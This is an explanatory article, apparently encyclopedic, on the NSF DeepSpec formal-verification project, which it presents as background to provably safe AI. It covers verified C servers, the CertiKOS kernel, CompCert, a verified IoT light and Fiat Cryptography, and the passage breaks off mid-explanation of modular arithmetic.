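# The NSF DeepSpec Expedition: verified software from 2016 and its place in arguments for provably safe AI

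## The award and the idea of a deep specification

The Science of Deep Specification (DeepSpec) was a research project that aimed to prove whole computer systems correct, from the processor up to the application. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it in January 2016 with a grant of $10 million over five years. Andrew Appel of Princeton University led the work, with teams at the University of Pennsylvania, Yale University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the statement covers. The same technique underlies proposals for provably safe AI, under which developers would deploy only AI systems or outputs that come with a machine-checked proof of safety.

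Expeditions in Computing, an NSF programme for large research teams, funded DeepSpec at its maximum of $2 million a year for five years. NSF counted such awards among the largest single investments of its computing directorate. The universities held separate, linked awards. Penn's, number CCF-1521539, came to $3,375,811 and ran from 15 December 2015 to 30 November 2021, about a year longer than the planned five, according to the NSF record in Grantome, a database of research grants. Princeton's, number CCF-1521602, came to $3,453,419, and *Andrew W. Appel, Curriculum Vitae* dates it 2015–22.

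Each senior researcher brought a line of work to the project. Appel and Lennart Beringer at Princeton built tools for proving C programs correct. Zhong Shao at Yale worked on an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine and keeps other programs apart. Adam Chlipala at MIT worked on processor design. At Penn, Stephanie Weirich studied the programming language Haskell, Benjamin Pierce studied the use of random testing to check code against its specification, and Steve Zdancewic studied LLVM, a widely used framework for building compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code).

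### Specifications, proofs and the trusted base

A specification describes what a program does, not how it does it. Programmers mostly write specifications in English, as comments beside the code. Appel told Route Fifty (2016) that the project wanted to put this English part into logic. The result is a formal specification, which states in mathematical logic what a program or device must do.

Getting one right is harder than it looks. Take a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and suppose its specification requires only that the output be in order, each number no larger than the next. A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers each occurring the same number of times:

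for every list *l*: Sorted(sort(*l*)) and Permutation(*l*, sort(*l*))

The second condition is not enough alone, because a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for each input. The wording about repeats matters too, because if the specification required only the same set of values, a routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

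A proof that a sorting program returns the same numbers in order covers every possible list, whereas testing checks only some. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in an ordered list. The proof first shows that inserting a number leaves the list ordered, then that the step adds this number and loses none of the others. The empty list is already sorted, so the result follows for lists of every length by induction. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software in which a small checker verifies each step. DeepSpec used one called Coq, since renamed Rocq. Appel told Route Fifty that coming up with a proof is the creative part and that checking it is "completely mechanical."

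The checker cannot check whether the definition of "Sorted" matches what its author intended. That definition is part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to. The trusted base also includes the checker itself, the processor and, unless someone has verified it too, the compiler. This specification does not cover running time, so an impractically slow routine could satisfy it. *The HACMS program*, a paper on a US military research effort in formal methods, cautions more generally that results hold only if the assumptions do, and that the guarantees may be weaker than needed.

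### Formal, rich, live and two-sided

*Position paper* (Appel, Beringer and colleagues, 2017), published in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, sets out the team's central idea. It calls a specification deep if it has four properties. The specification must be formal, written in a mathematical notation with a clear meaning. It must be rich, describing complex behaviour in detail. It must be live, connected to the code by machine-checkable proofs. And it must be two-sided, connected both to the implementation and to its clients, the programs that use it.

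A toy compiler from Pierce's (2016) conference keynote, *The Science of Deep Specification*, shows that a specification can have some of the first three properties without the others. The compiler turns arithmetic such as (10 × 4) + 2 into instructions for a simple machine: push 10, push 4, multiply, push 2, add. An English sentence requiring the instructions to compute the right number is rich, but neither formal nor live. The compiler's type, which guarantees only that an expression goes in and a list of instructions comes out, is formal and live but not rich. Unit tests on chosen examples fall in between. Pierce's first version of the compiler translated the left operand of a multiplication twice and ignored the right one. Tests on 0 × 3 and 2 × 2 still passed, because squaring 0 or 2 gives the correct answer. Only the test on 3 × 1 exposed the error, by returning 9 instead of 3.

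Pierce then replaced the examples with one equation, which says that running the compiled code on an empty stack leaves exactly the value of the expression:

for every expression *e*: execute([ ], compile(*e*)) = [eval(*e*)]

QuickChick, Pierce's random-testing tool for Coq, tested the equation on generated expressions and found another bug after four tests. It reduced the failing case to 3 − 0, where the machine subtracted the operands in the wrong order. A Coq proof of the equation covers every expression. Sources differ on whether testing alone can make a specification "live". The SPLASH keynote abstract accepts either proofs or random testing as the link to the code, while the 2017 definition requires proofs.

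Two-sidedness was the property the team emphasized most, and the sorting routine shows why. Someone who only implements the routine has no reason to notice that "in order" is too weak a specification, since a weak specification makes the proof easier. The weakness shows up when someone tries to verify a client program that sorts a membership list and then searches it. That proof requires every name on the old list to be on the new one, which doesn't follow from the output being in order. A client's author who writes the specification alone may make the opposite mistake, assuming whatever is convenient, including things that no implementation provides, and end up with a valid proof that rests on a false premise. When implementers must prove the same specification that clients rely on, both kinds of error tend to surface.

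The researchers had run into mismatched specifications in their own work. Slides from the project's first year by Appel, Pierce and colleagues, *The Science of Deep Specification*, show three systems that depended on a formal definition of the C language: the verified compiler CompCert, Princeton's program logic for C and Yale's kernel CertiKOS. Their definitions did not match, and reconciling them took work on both sides between 2006 and 2015. Pierce (2019), a later talk with the same title, describes a similar repair to seL4, a kernel that another group had verified in about 20 person-years. That group later spent about four person-years proving the correctness of a tool for setting up secure configurations of the kernel. One and a half of those person-years went into revising the kernel's specification and proof, because the original specification had left too much of the kernel's behaviour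 open.

### A trial on Haskell's containers library

These examples concern software written with proof in mind. A group based mostly at Penn tried the idea on code that other people had written for speed. In *Applying hs-to-coq to real-world Haskell code*, Breitner, Spector-Zabusky and colleagues (2018) verified the two finite-set modules of containers, a library of data structures on which more than 4,000 public Haskell packages depend. Data.Set stores elements in a search tree that it keeps balanced. No subtree may be more than three times the size of its sibling, unless the two together hold at most one element. Data.IntSet stores only integers and sorts them into branches by their binary digits.

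Their tool, hs-to-coq, translates Haskell types and functions into equivalent Coq definitions. It leaves the Haskell source untouched, and a separate text file lists every place where the translation needs special treatment. For example, the library uses a test of whether two values occupy the same memory as a shortcut, but Coq has no notion of memory. The researchers hid the test's definition and gave the proofs a single fact about it, that a "yes" implies the values are equal, so the proofs had to cover both results. Making the test always return "no" would also have been consistent, but it would have left the code for a "yes" unexamined. They also replaced Data.Set's machine integers with unbounded ones, reasoning that a set large enough to overflow would need at least 368 exabytes of storage. To check hs-to-coq itself, they translated the Coq code back into Haskell and ran the library's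 own tests on it, which passed.

What to prove was the harder question. Breitner and colleagues remark that the phrase "we have verified this piece of software" is meaningless on its own, and to avoid a specification that merely suited their proofs they took most of theirs from elsewhere:

- the library's validity checker and comments, for the shape a tree must keep;
- its test suite, whose general properties hs-to-coq turned into theorems automatically;
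- the rewrite rules that the Haskell compiler assumes when it optimises code that uses the library;
- the laws that Haskell programmers expect of equality, ordering and combination;
- the interface for finite sets in Coq's standard library, on which other Coq developments already rely.

Where these were insufficient, they wrote their own specification. It treats a set as a function that takes any possible element and returns whether it is in the set.

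They verified 66% of the functions that Data.Set offers to programmers and 49% of those in Data.IntSet, 1,202 lines of Haskell in all. Each line took 8.5 lines of proof on average, not counting more than 4,000 lines of supporting theory. They found no bugs in the library, but they did find that the validity checker for integer sets omitted necessary conditions, which the maintainers then added, and that a comment on the balancing code was misleading. An insight from the proof made the union of two sets 4% faster.

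The errors, then, were in the specifications, not the code, and the researchers found the faulty checker by comparing two descriptions of the same thing. This is decent evidence for drawing specifications from several sources, but weaker evidence for two-sidedness in the strict sense. The researchers were themselves clients of the ordering laws, since their proofs about Data.Set depend on those laws. For most of the other specifications, they argued from origin that a specification was presumably useful to clients because other people already relied on it.

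### What the team promised, and what it taught

The award abstract commits the project to connecting compilers, operating systems, program-analysis tools and processors at their specifications, and proving that they fit together. The early slides list voting systems, automotive software and data-centre infrastructure as candidates for an end-to-end demonstration. The project also planned workshops for industry and a board of advisers. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016), the board included people from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Quviq, a company that tests automotive software. The programme for the project's 2017 workshop, on the PLDI conference site, also mentions pilot collaborations with specific companies.

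Teaching was a large part of the plan, since companies cannot use specifications without engineers who can read them. Pierce and co-authors already had an online textbook, *Software Foundations*, in which the exercises are proofs that Coq checks. Dozens of universities used it by 2016. During the award it became a series, with the original material filling the first two volumes, on logic and on programming languages. Appel's *Verified Functional Algorithms* followed in 2017 as the third, a volume on QuickChick is the fourth, and Appel's CV dates the fifth, *Verifiable C*, to 2021. Drafts circulated earlier, and *dsss18*, DeepSpec's collection of lecture material for the 2018 summer school, contains all five volumes.

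The first summer school took place in Philadelphia in July 2017, for graduate students, academics and industrial engineers. Pierce (2017) later announced in *DeepSpec summer school is online!* that anyone could use the school's lectures and exercises. A participant who blogs as jstolarek (2017) called it "the best research meeting I have ever attended". A second school followed in 2018, and the organisers invited applications for a third, in New Haven in July 2020. Pierce's 2016 keynote also describes new undergraduate courses to replace the standard ones on compilers and operating systems. Students in the new courses would read specifications and test code against them but write no proofs. The team planned to compare these courses with the older versions at the same universities.

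### Doubts at the start

The researchers themselves raised the objection of cost. Weirich told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the software industry had found specifications "not cost-effective at all" and had come to regard them as something professors do. Weirich disagreed. Pierce told Penn Today that proofs could be three, four or ten times as large as the software, and the containers study later fell within that range. The team's answer was to verify selectively. Appel conceded to Route Fifty that "not all software is worth proving correct" and named kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries as software that is. Pierce suggested that random testing against a specification might be enough for less critical code.

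Steve Wilson, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Can All Software Bugs and Vulnerabilities Be Eliminated?* (2016), doubted that the people with a stake in a system could review a specification written in logic. He also blamed many bugs on overconfidence and the rush to release, which a better notation would not fix. Robert Constable, a Cornell computer scientist who works on verification, raised a related difficulty in The Pennsylvania Gazette. One can ask a self-driving car to stay in its lane, but it is unclear what that means when the markings disappear or the road is closed. Two-sided specifications partly address these concerns. If a proof joins the layers of a system, an error in a specification between two layers will block the proof, so nobody outside the team has to review that specification. But a top-level specification, such as "stay in your lane", has no client proof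 above it to expose errors in it.

A blogger writing as egdaylight argued that the promise that proved properties "will actually hold when the program runs" is a category mistake, because mathematics can prove things about a model of a program but never about the electronic object in a machine. The objection is correct about the wording but matters less in practice, because the trusted base already includes the assumption that the model matches the machine. Verifying the compiler and the processor design narrows the gap between the two, but some model of the hardware must always be taken on trust.

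### What existed before 2016

Many of the tools and methods that DeepSpec used predate the award. CompCert came from Xavier Leroy's group at the French institute Inria. Appel's home page, *Andrew W. Appel*, dates the Verified Software Toolchain, Princeton's system for proofs about C programs, to 2006, and CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Coq, to 2014. By January 2015, the Yale group had presented its method for CertiKOS in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, by Gu, Guo and colleagues, which already used the term "deep specification". The early slides also list verified LLVM optimisations and verified code for two cryptographic functions as finished work.

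Appel's CV lists a $6.1 million award from the US defence research agency DARPA for verifying vehicle software. It ran from 2012 to 2017, overlapping with the NSF funding, and was larger than Princeton's share of DeepSpec. Work on the formal specification of Haskell's core language had not started when the team drew up its plans. The early slides call the existing systems "individually impressive" but disconnected, and describe the project's purpose as finding out how to connect them, not building a single stack.

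## A network server proved correct from its C code to its behaviour on the network

The Princeton, Penn and Yale teams chose a web server for small connected devices as their joint goal. *From C to Interaction Trees* (Koh, Li et al., 2019) describes a first step, a much simpler server that stores a single message. When a client connects and sends a new message of fixed length, the server stores it and sends back the previous one. For example, if messages are three bytes long and the server starts with 000, a client that sends abc receives 000. If the next client sends xyz, it receives abc.

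This "swap server" has no encryption, authentication or request headers. But like a real web server, it communicates over TCP, the internet protocol that delivers each connection's bytes reliably and in order. It also serves many clients at once and is written in ordinary C. As far as its developers knew, nobody had previously proved the functional correctness of a networked server written in C.

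### Interaction trees

The top-level specification describes a server that deals with one client at a time. In simplified form it is a loop:

```
serve(connections, stored):
    choose a connection c
    new ← receive a message on c
    send stored on c
    serve(connections, new)
```

The full version can also accept a new connection on each pass. Koh and colleagues needed a way to write such loops in logic. A function from inputs to outputs doesn't work well because a server has no final output, and what a client sends next may depend on what the server has just sent.

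They used interaction trees, which describe a program by its exchanges with its surroundings. There are three ways to build one:

- Ret *r* stops with the result *r*.
- Vis *e k* performs a visible event *e*, such as receiving a number, and continues as *k* prescribes for whatever response comes back.
- Tau *t* takes a silent internal step and continues as the tree *t*.

A program that repeats every number it receives, forever, looks like this:

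echo = Vis Input (*x* ↦ Vis (Output *x*) (_ ↦ echo))

The tree branches at Input, with one branch for each number that might arrive. Each branch outputs its number and then leads to another copy of the whole tree. Coq normally accepts only functions that terminate, but it also allows infinite structures if each step of the definition produces another piece of the structure. Tau, which marks a silent step, provides that piece when a program computes forever without doing anything visible, so the program's tree is an endless chain of Taus. Two trees count as equivalent if they differ only by finite runs of Taus.

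A trace records the events along one path through a tree and the responses to them. One tree refines another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second. An implementation that refines its specification therefore does only what the specification permits, though it need not do all of it.

### Allowing for the network

Plain refinement would be too strict for the swap server. Suppose Ann sends abc and Bob sends xyz a moment later. The server receives ab from Ann, then all of xyz from Bob, then Ann's c. Bob's message is complete first, so he gets 000 and Ann gets xyz. No practical server would finish with Ann before reading Bob's bytes, because that would be slow. The network can also reorder data between connections, since TCP only guarantees the order of bytes within each one.

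Koh and colleagues therefore compared behaviours as clients see them from across the network. They modelled the network as a machine that holds bytes in transit on each connection and releases them after any delay. A trace at the server's end then corresponds to many possible traces at the clients' end. Their condition, network refinement, is:

for every client-side trace *t*: if the implementation can give rise to *t*, then the one-client-at-a-time specification can also give rise to *t*

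The specification allows Ann and Bob's exchange, because serving Bob and then Ann could have produced it. The theorem rules out both of them receiving 000, because no order of service could produce that result. It also rules out a reply to a client that has sent only part of a message.

The theorem does not guarantee that the server ever replies. A network can drop every packet after some point, and from outside this looks the same as a server that has stopped, so the specification lets the server stop at any time. A program that accepted connections and then did nothing would satisfy the specification. Koh and colleagues state this limitation, which comes partly from their tools, since the Verified Software Toolchain did not support proofs that something eventually happens.

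### From the specification to the C program

The C program runs in a single loop. On each pass, it checks with the operating system which connections are ready, accepts any new client, and then reads or writes whatever bytes it can on each existing connection. For each connection, it keeps two buffers and a record of whether it is receiving or sending.

This is very different from the four-line specification, so the researchers added an implementation model between the two. The model is an interaction tree with the buffers and connection states of the C program but none of its pointers or memory layout. The researchers proved in Coq that the model network-refines the specification. The proof follows the model step by step, and the specification advances only when the server accepts a connection and when it has received a complete message and swapped it with the stored one.

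The proof that the C program stays within the model uses Princeton's Verified Software Toolchain (VST). In VST, a programmer gives each function a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that if the first holds before a call, the second holds after it. VST uses separation logic, in which an assertion describes only the memory a function needs. A proof about one buffer can then ignore the rest of memory, which matters in C because any two pointers might refer to the same place.

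VST had until then dealt only with self-contained libraries. For the server, the team added an assertion, written ITree(*t*), that works like a permit: the program may perform the exchanges in *t* and no others. Each call to the operating system uses up the first event on the permit. For a function that reads one character from the console, the rule is:

{ITree(*r* ← read; *k r*)} x = getchar() {ITree(*k* x)}

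Before the call, the program must hold a permit that begins with a read. Afterwards it holds the rest of the permit, which may depend on the character it read. The server's rule for receiving data from a client works the same way, except that a failed call leaves the permit unchanged. The server's main function starts with the whole implementation model as its permit, so a finished proof means that the program never performs a network operation outside the model. Each pass of the C loop handles every ready connection, but the model handles only one connection per pass, so the proof matches each C pass to several model passes.

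### The compiler and the kernel

VST proofs are about C programs, but processors run machine code. CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified compiler, connects the two. Its theorem is that if a C program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, everything the compiled program does is something the C program could have done. C leaves the effect of many errors undefined, such as following a null pointer. A program with a VST proof never reaches such an error, so it has the defined meaning that the theorem requires. Leroy reported in 2009 that 76% of CompCert's Coq development was correctness proof and 14% was the compiler itself, more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

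The server also depends on an operating system, and the researchers ran it on macOS, Linux and CertiKOS, Yale's verified kernel. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) describes the multicore version, mC2, which has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly. On a computer with several processors, the instructions of different programs can interleave in an enormous number of ways. So the Yale group verified one thread at a time, representing all the others as an environment that may respond with any valid list of events, and then proved that the separate results combine. They also built the kernel in layers, so that the proof of each layer relies only on the specification of the one below.

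Their main theorem is that anything any program does on the real kernel, it could also do on a machine where the kernel's specification replaces its code. It follows that every system call (a program's request to the kernel) obeys its specification and eventually returns, and that the kernel has no buffer overflows or data races. The sequential kernel took about two person-years and the work on concurrency about two more. The concurrent features alone needed 50,000 lines of proof scripts, on top of some 40,000 lines of supporting definitions and lemmas.

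The proof also exposed a bug that no test had caught. The kernel's locks work like numbered tickets at a shop counter, and the waiting code looped while the number being served was less than the thread's own ticket. Ticket numbers have 32 bits, so they return to 0 after the highest one. The number being served is never less than 0, so a thread with ticket 0 would take the lock immediately, even if another thread still held it. A test would need billions of lock requests to reach this case. The researchers also found a bug in a synchronisation routine from a popular operating-systems textbook, which could leave waiting threads stuck.

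The trusted base of mC2 includes 450 lines of system-call specification and 943 lines describing the hardware, as well as Coq's proof checker and the assembler. The proof leaves out the code that starts the machine, the program loader and some device drivers. It also assumes that processors see each other's memory operations in one common order, which simplifies how x86 chips behave. Gu and colleagues expected the proof to hold under a more accurate model but had not shown that it did.

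### Which links the proof covered

Koh and colleagues had a complete proof of their theorem from the top specification to the compiled C program. Below that, the chain was still partly informal:

| Link | Status in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Top specification to implementation model | Proof in Coq |
| Implementation model to C program | Proof in VST |
| C program to assembly code | CompCert's existing proof |
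| VST's rules for network calls to CertiKOS's specification of them | Partial proof for the receive call only |
| CertiKOS's specification of network calls to its TCP code | Comparison by hand |

The server ran on CertiKOS, a verified kernel, but the two proofs were not connected. VST's rules for network calls and a few library functions were axioms, and CertiKOS had no verified TCP code. The server's trusted base therefore contained the axioms, the operating system and the network model, as well as the top specification and the proof checker.

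The proofs were hard to join partly because VST and CertiKOS model memory differently. VST uses CompCert's model, in which memory consists of separate blocks, and adds bookkeeping about ownership, while CertiKOS treats memory as one flat range of addresses. A more mundane obstacle was that the two used different versions of Coq. These mismatches arose even though both groups were part of DeepSpec and shared a proof assistant and a compiler.

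### Testing against the same specification

An interaction tree can be run as well as reasoned about, so the researchers could test the server before putting effort into a proof. Their test client opened several connections, sent random messages and recorded what came back. It then searched for a reordering of the record that the top specification allows. If it found none, it reduced the failing case to a smaller one and reported an error.

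These tests found no bugs in the server. To see whether they could, the researchers planted 12 plausible errors, such as bad pointers and off-by-one mistakes, and repeated the tests 29 times for each. In every run, the tests caught five of the errors on the first attempt and six more by the second. The last error, a changed return value in the receive call, took up to nine attempts. It sometimes made the server stop replying, and because the specification doesn't guarantee a reply, the tester discarded as many as 3,000 cases as uninformative.

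Testing can also show whether a specification describes software already in use. In *Model-Based Testing of Networked Applications*, Li, Pierce and Zdancewic (2021) specified part of the web protocol HTTP/1.1 as an interaction tree and automatically derived a tester from it. The tester expects to receive a message wherever the server model sends one, and generates and sends a message wherever the model receives one.

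Testing was hard mainly because the tester cannot see the server's internal state. A web server may choose a tag for each version of a page, and a client can ask the server to replace the page only if the tag hasn't changed. The HTTP standard doesn't limit what a tag may look like, so the tester treats an unseen tag as an unknown and uses each response to narrow down its possible values. When the server accepts or refuses a request, the tester considers both the possibility that the tag matched and the possibility that it didn't, and rejects the server only when neither is consistent with the responses.

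Li and colleagues found violations of the standard for such conditional requests in the latest versions of both Apache and Nginx, two of the most widely used web servers. When established software appears to violate a standard, either the software or the formal reading of the standard might be wrong. Still, it is much better to find the disagreement this way than after proving a new server correct against a specification that existing clients and servers don't follow.

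### How far later work closed the gaps

In 2020, Mansky, Honoré and Appel joined VST to CertiKOS for two simpler system calls, which read and write one character on the console (*Connecting Higher-Order Separation Logic to a First-Order Outside World*). Their method relies on such calls touching only plain bytes. They can strip VST's bookkeeping from memory before the call, apply the kernel's specification, and restore the bookkeeping afterwards, because the call does not change the rest of memory. They estimated that about 140 of roughly 210 general-purpose Linux system calls fit this pattern, including those for files and network sockets.

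The result removed the kernel's code for the two calls from the trusted base. It still assumed that the switch from the program to the kernel and back looks to the program like an ordinary function call. Mansky and colleagues judged that they had covered "more than half of the distance" between VST and CertiKOS. Because CertiKOS discards characters when its input buffer is full, they could prove only that each character a program reads corresponds to a distinct character that arrived earlier, not that the program receives every character that arrives.

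In 2021, *Verifying an HTTP Key-Value Server with Interaction Trees and VST* presented the swap server's successor, a C program that stores values under names and serves them through a subset of HTTP/1.1. It came with a verified library of 34 string functions, 17 of them standard ones that other C programs could reuse. For the server's network calls, the team proved a refinement between the specification that the program relies on and CertiKOS's specification inside the kernel, a link that the swap server had mostly lacked.

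That made the successor more realistic and better connected. However, the new link joins one specification to another, so it does not verify the TCP code beneath them. The MIT group did extend its verification down to the processor, but for a much simpler device without a general-purpose operating system.

### What the Csmith study found

The best independent evidence on the value of such proofs concerns CompCert and predates DeepSpec. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler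 they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had bugs too. Six wrong-code bugs came from its front end, which reads the source text and works out types, and which Leroy's team had not verified. One made the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*) evaluate to false, although the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an invalid instruction even though its proof still held. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

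Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code errors in CompCert and found none in its verified optimising passes, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, partly because Leroy's team had responded to the bug reports by verifying more of the front end.

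This is strong evidence, since the testers had every incentive to find a bug and had found them everywhere else. But Csmith at that time generated no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the tests gave no evidence about those features. Ordinary compilers also improved. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported a million overnight tests of LLVM without a crash or a miscompilation. LLVM reached that point after years of bug reports and repairs, however, whereas CompCert's optimisers had passed from the start. In *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr took the study as a reason to use both proof and testing, since tests check proved code independently of the proof. A reply to the post added that Csmith had helped validate CompCert's formal definition of C, which no proof about the compiler can do.

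### What became of the tools

Interaction trees have found the widest use beyond the original server. *Interaction Trees*, by Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), developed them into a general method for describing recursive programs with side effects. One co-author worked at BedRock Systems, which built verified virtualisation software. Penn's formal model of LLVM's internal language also uses interaction trees. *Choice Trees* (2022) extended the structure with nondeterministic choice and applied it to programs with several cooperating threads, and *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) extended it to programs that pass other programs around as data. *Testing by Dualization* (2022) extended the server project's testing method from web servers to tools that keep copies of files in sync.

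Researchers later used VST to verify other widely needed code, including a version of malloc and free, the C functions that allocate and release memory. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert for safety-critical embedded software.

Ronghui Gu and Zhong Shao, two of CertiKOS's developers, founded CertiK, which mainly audits smart contracts. These are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They are good candidates for formal verification because they are short, hard to change once released, and costly when wrong. But CertiK's audits typically consist of manual review and automated analysis, so customers do not usually get a machine-checked theorem like the one about mC2.

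## A device proved correct from processor to application, and cryptographic code in browsers

The web server's proof did not cover the kernel's TCP code or anything beneath it. Adam Chlipala's group at MIT chose a simpler device, a controller that switches a light on and off in response to network messages, and verified it down to the processor. The same group built Fiat Cryptography, which generates arithmetic code for encryption together with a proof that the code is correct. Chrome and Firefox both use code it generated.

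*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) presented the controller as a DeepSpec result. Fiat Cryptography's link to the award is less direct. Its paper credits a Google research award and three NSF grants, without saying what each paid for. One of the grants, CCF-1521584, is probably MIT's share of the DeepSpec funding, because its number falls between those of Penn's and Princeton's DeepSpec awards.

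### The networked light

Chlipala and colleagues called the light the first DeepSpec result to cover the project's whole planned range, though with much simpler parts and work from only one of the four universities. The light has no operating system, so its program runs directly on the processor.

The group first built a working controller from ordinary parts, using a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled by GCC. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published definition of the instructions a processor must execute and what each one does. The researchers then wrote their own hardware and software in Coq, and showed that their hardware worked with the compiled C code and their software worked on the commercial microcontroller. This gave some evidence that their formal definition of RISC-V matched the one manufacturers use.

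The software consists of an application, which acts on each message, and drivers, which operate devices such as the Ethernet card by reading and writing memory addresses reserved for those devices. The software is written in bedrock2, a simple C-like language with its own program logic. A small verified compiler translates bedrock2 into RISC-V machine code.

The processor comes from Kami, a Coq framework for designing hardware and proving it correct. A Kami design consists of modules, each with its own registers and rules for updating them. The light's processor has a four-stage pipeline, so it starts later instructions before finishing earlier ones. This saves time but can cause errors, for example when an instruction needs a result that an earlier one has not yet stored. The proof shows that a much simpler machine, which completes one instruction at a time, could also have done anything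 the pipelined processor does at its connections to the outside.

The software proofs had to allow for devices whose replies nobody can predict. When a driver reads a register on the Ethernet card, almost any value may come back. Andres Erbsen's MIT thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, describes a technique for this called omnisemantics. Each rule of the language covers all possible outcomes of a step at once. For reading from a device, the rule is roughly:

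"read *v*, then continue" guarantees *Q* if, for every value *v* that the device may return, the continuation guarantees *Q*

According to the thesis, this style makes a compiler much easier to prove correct, because the proof can follow the source program step by step even where the program's behaviour is not fully determined.

### What the final theorem covers

The theorem covers the processor with the compiled program in its memory. At any point in its run, whatever data has arrived, the processor's reads and writes to the devices form the beginning of a sequence that the top specification allows. Such a sequence starts with device setup, followed by any number of rounds. In each round, the controller finds no message, discards an invalid one, or receives a valid command and sets the light accordingly. A malformed packet therefore cannot take over the controller. As with the swap server,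 however, a device that stopped responding would still satisfy the theorem.

The proof combines three results:

- under the rules of bedrock2, the program produces only sequences that the top specification allows;
- under the rules of RISC-V, the compiled code produces only sequences that the bedrock2 program could produce;
- under the rules of Kami, the processor produces only sequences that the rules of RISC-V allow.

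Together they imply that the processor, running the compiled code, produces only allowed sequences. This conclusion is stated without reference to bedrock2 or RISC-V, so nobody has to trust the group's definitions of them. Suppose the definition of RISC-V had reversed the two operands of subtraction. If the processor subtracted in the normal order, its proof would fail. If it followed the mistaken definition, both the processor and the compiler could be proved correct, and the light would still work because the compiled code would match the processor. The mistake would matter only to someone who ran other RISC-V programs on that processor. The group had two definitions of RISC-V, one suited to hardware proofs and one to software proofs, and proved that they match.

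The trusted base still includes Coq's proof checker, the top specification, Kami's model of hardware, the tools that turn the Kami design into a circuit on a reprogrammable chip, the Ethernet card and the light switch. But the proofs use only standard axioms, whereas the swap server relied on axioms about its network calls. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues describe their work on the light as the first verification of a realistic embedded system at this depth. The few earlier attempts to verify every interface had simplified the task with invented instruction sets, unrealistic input and output, or applications that interacted little with the outside world.

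### Bugs in systems that already had proofs

Bugs in three verified distributed systems show why the joins between layers matter. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several machines. They read the code and specifications, and tested the servers by disturbing the network and the file system. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

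| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, since such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and the researchers found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems. But the bugs they did find in the verified systems were serious. Verdi's server assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when TCP delivered only part of one. Verdi also let a client hide a second command inside the name of a stored item, after which other reads returned the wrong values. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make an old update overwrite a newer one.

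Most of these faults lay in a few hundred lines of code and specification at the edges of the proof. Extending the proof through the shim layer would have exposed Verdi's assumption that requests arrive whole, because no accurate model of TCP supports it. A longer proof would have caught Chapar's bug only if the network model allowed duplicate packets, and that model stays in the trusted base however many layers of software the proof covers.

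Joining layers would not have fixed the verification tools either, and two of the bugs could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. A proof about a client that needed this guarantee would have revealed the gap. Fonseca and colleagues recommend such proofs, which amount to two-sided specifications. Their sample was small and all three systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

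### Generating arithmetic with its proof

Fiat Cryptography deals with a single component. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server usually agree on a secret key by elliptic-curve cryptography, which requires a lot of arithmetic modulo a large prime. The prime for Curve25519, a widely used curve, is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Processors work on 32 or 64 bits at a time, so a program must split each number into pieces, called limbs. Experts used to write this code by hand for each combination of prime and processor.

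In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues collected 26 bugs from cryptographic libraries. In one implementation, one of 16,184 repetitive lines added a carry to the wrong variable. Another bug was so rare that a random test had at most about a one in 50 million chance of triggering it. Verifying each routine separately also wasted effort. An earlier project had needed 27 times as many assertions for multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm was the same.

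The fast code depends on a way to find remainders without division. To reduce 4,042 modulo 97, note that 97 is 100 − 3, so each hundred can be replaced by 3. That gives 42 + 3 × 40 = 162, and a second pass gives 62 + 3 × 1 = 65, the correct remainder. In general:

(*a* + *s·b*) mod (*s* − *c*) = (*a* + *c·b*) mod (*s* − *c*)

For Curve25519, *s* is 2²⁵⁵ and *c* is 19. The smaller prime 2¹²⁷ − 1 makes a simpler example. On a 64-bit processor, a number *x* below it can have three limbs of 43, 42 and 42 bits:

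*x* = *x*₀ + 2⁴³·*x*₁ + 2⁸⁵·*x*₂

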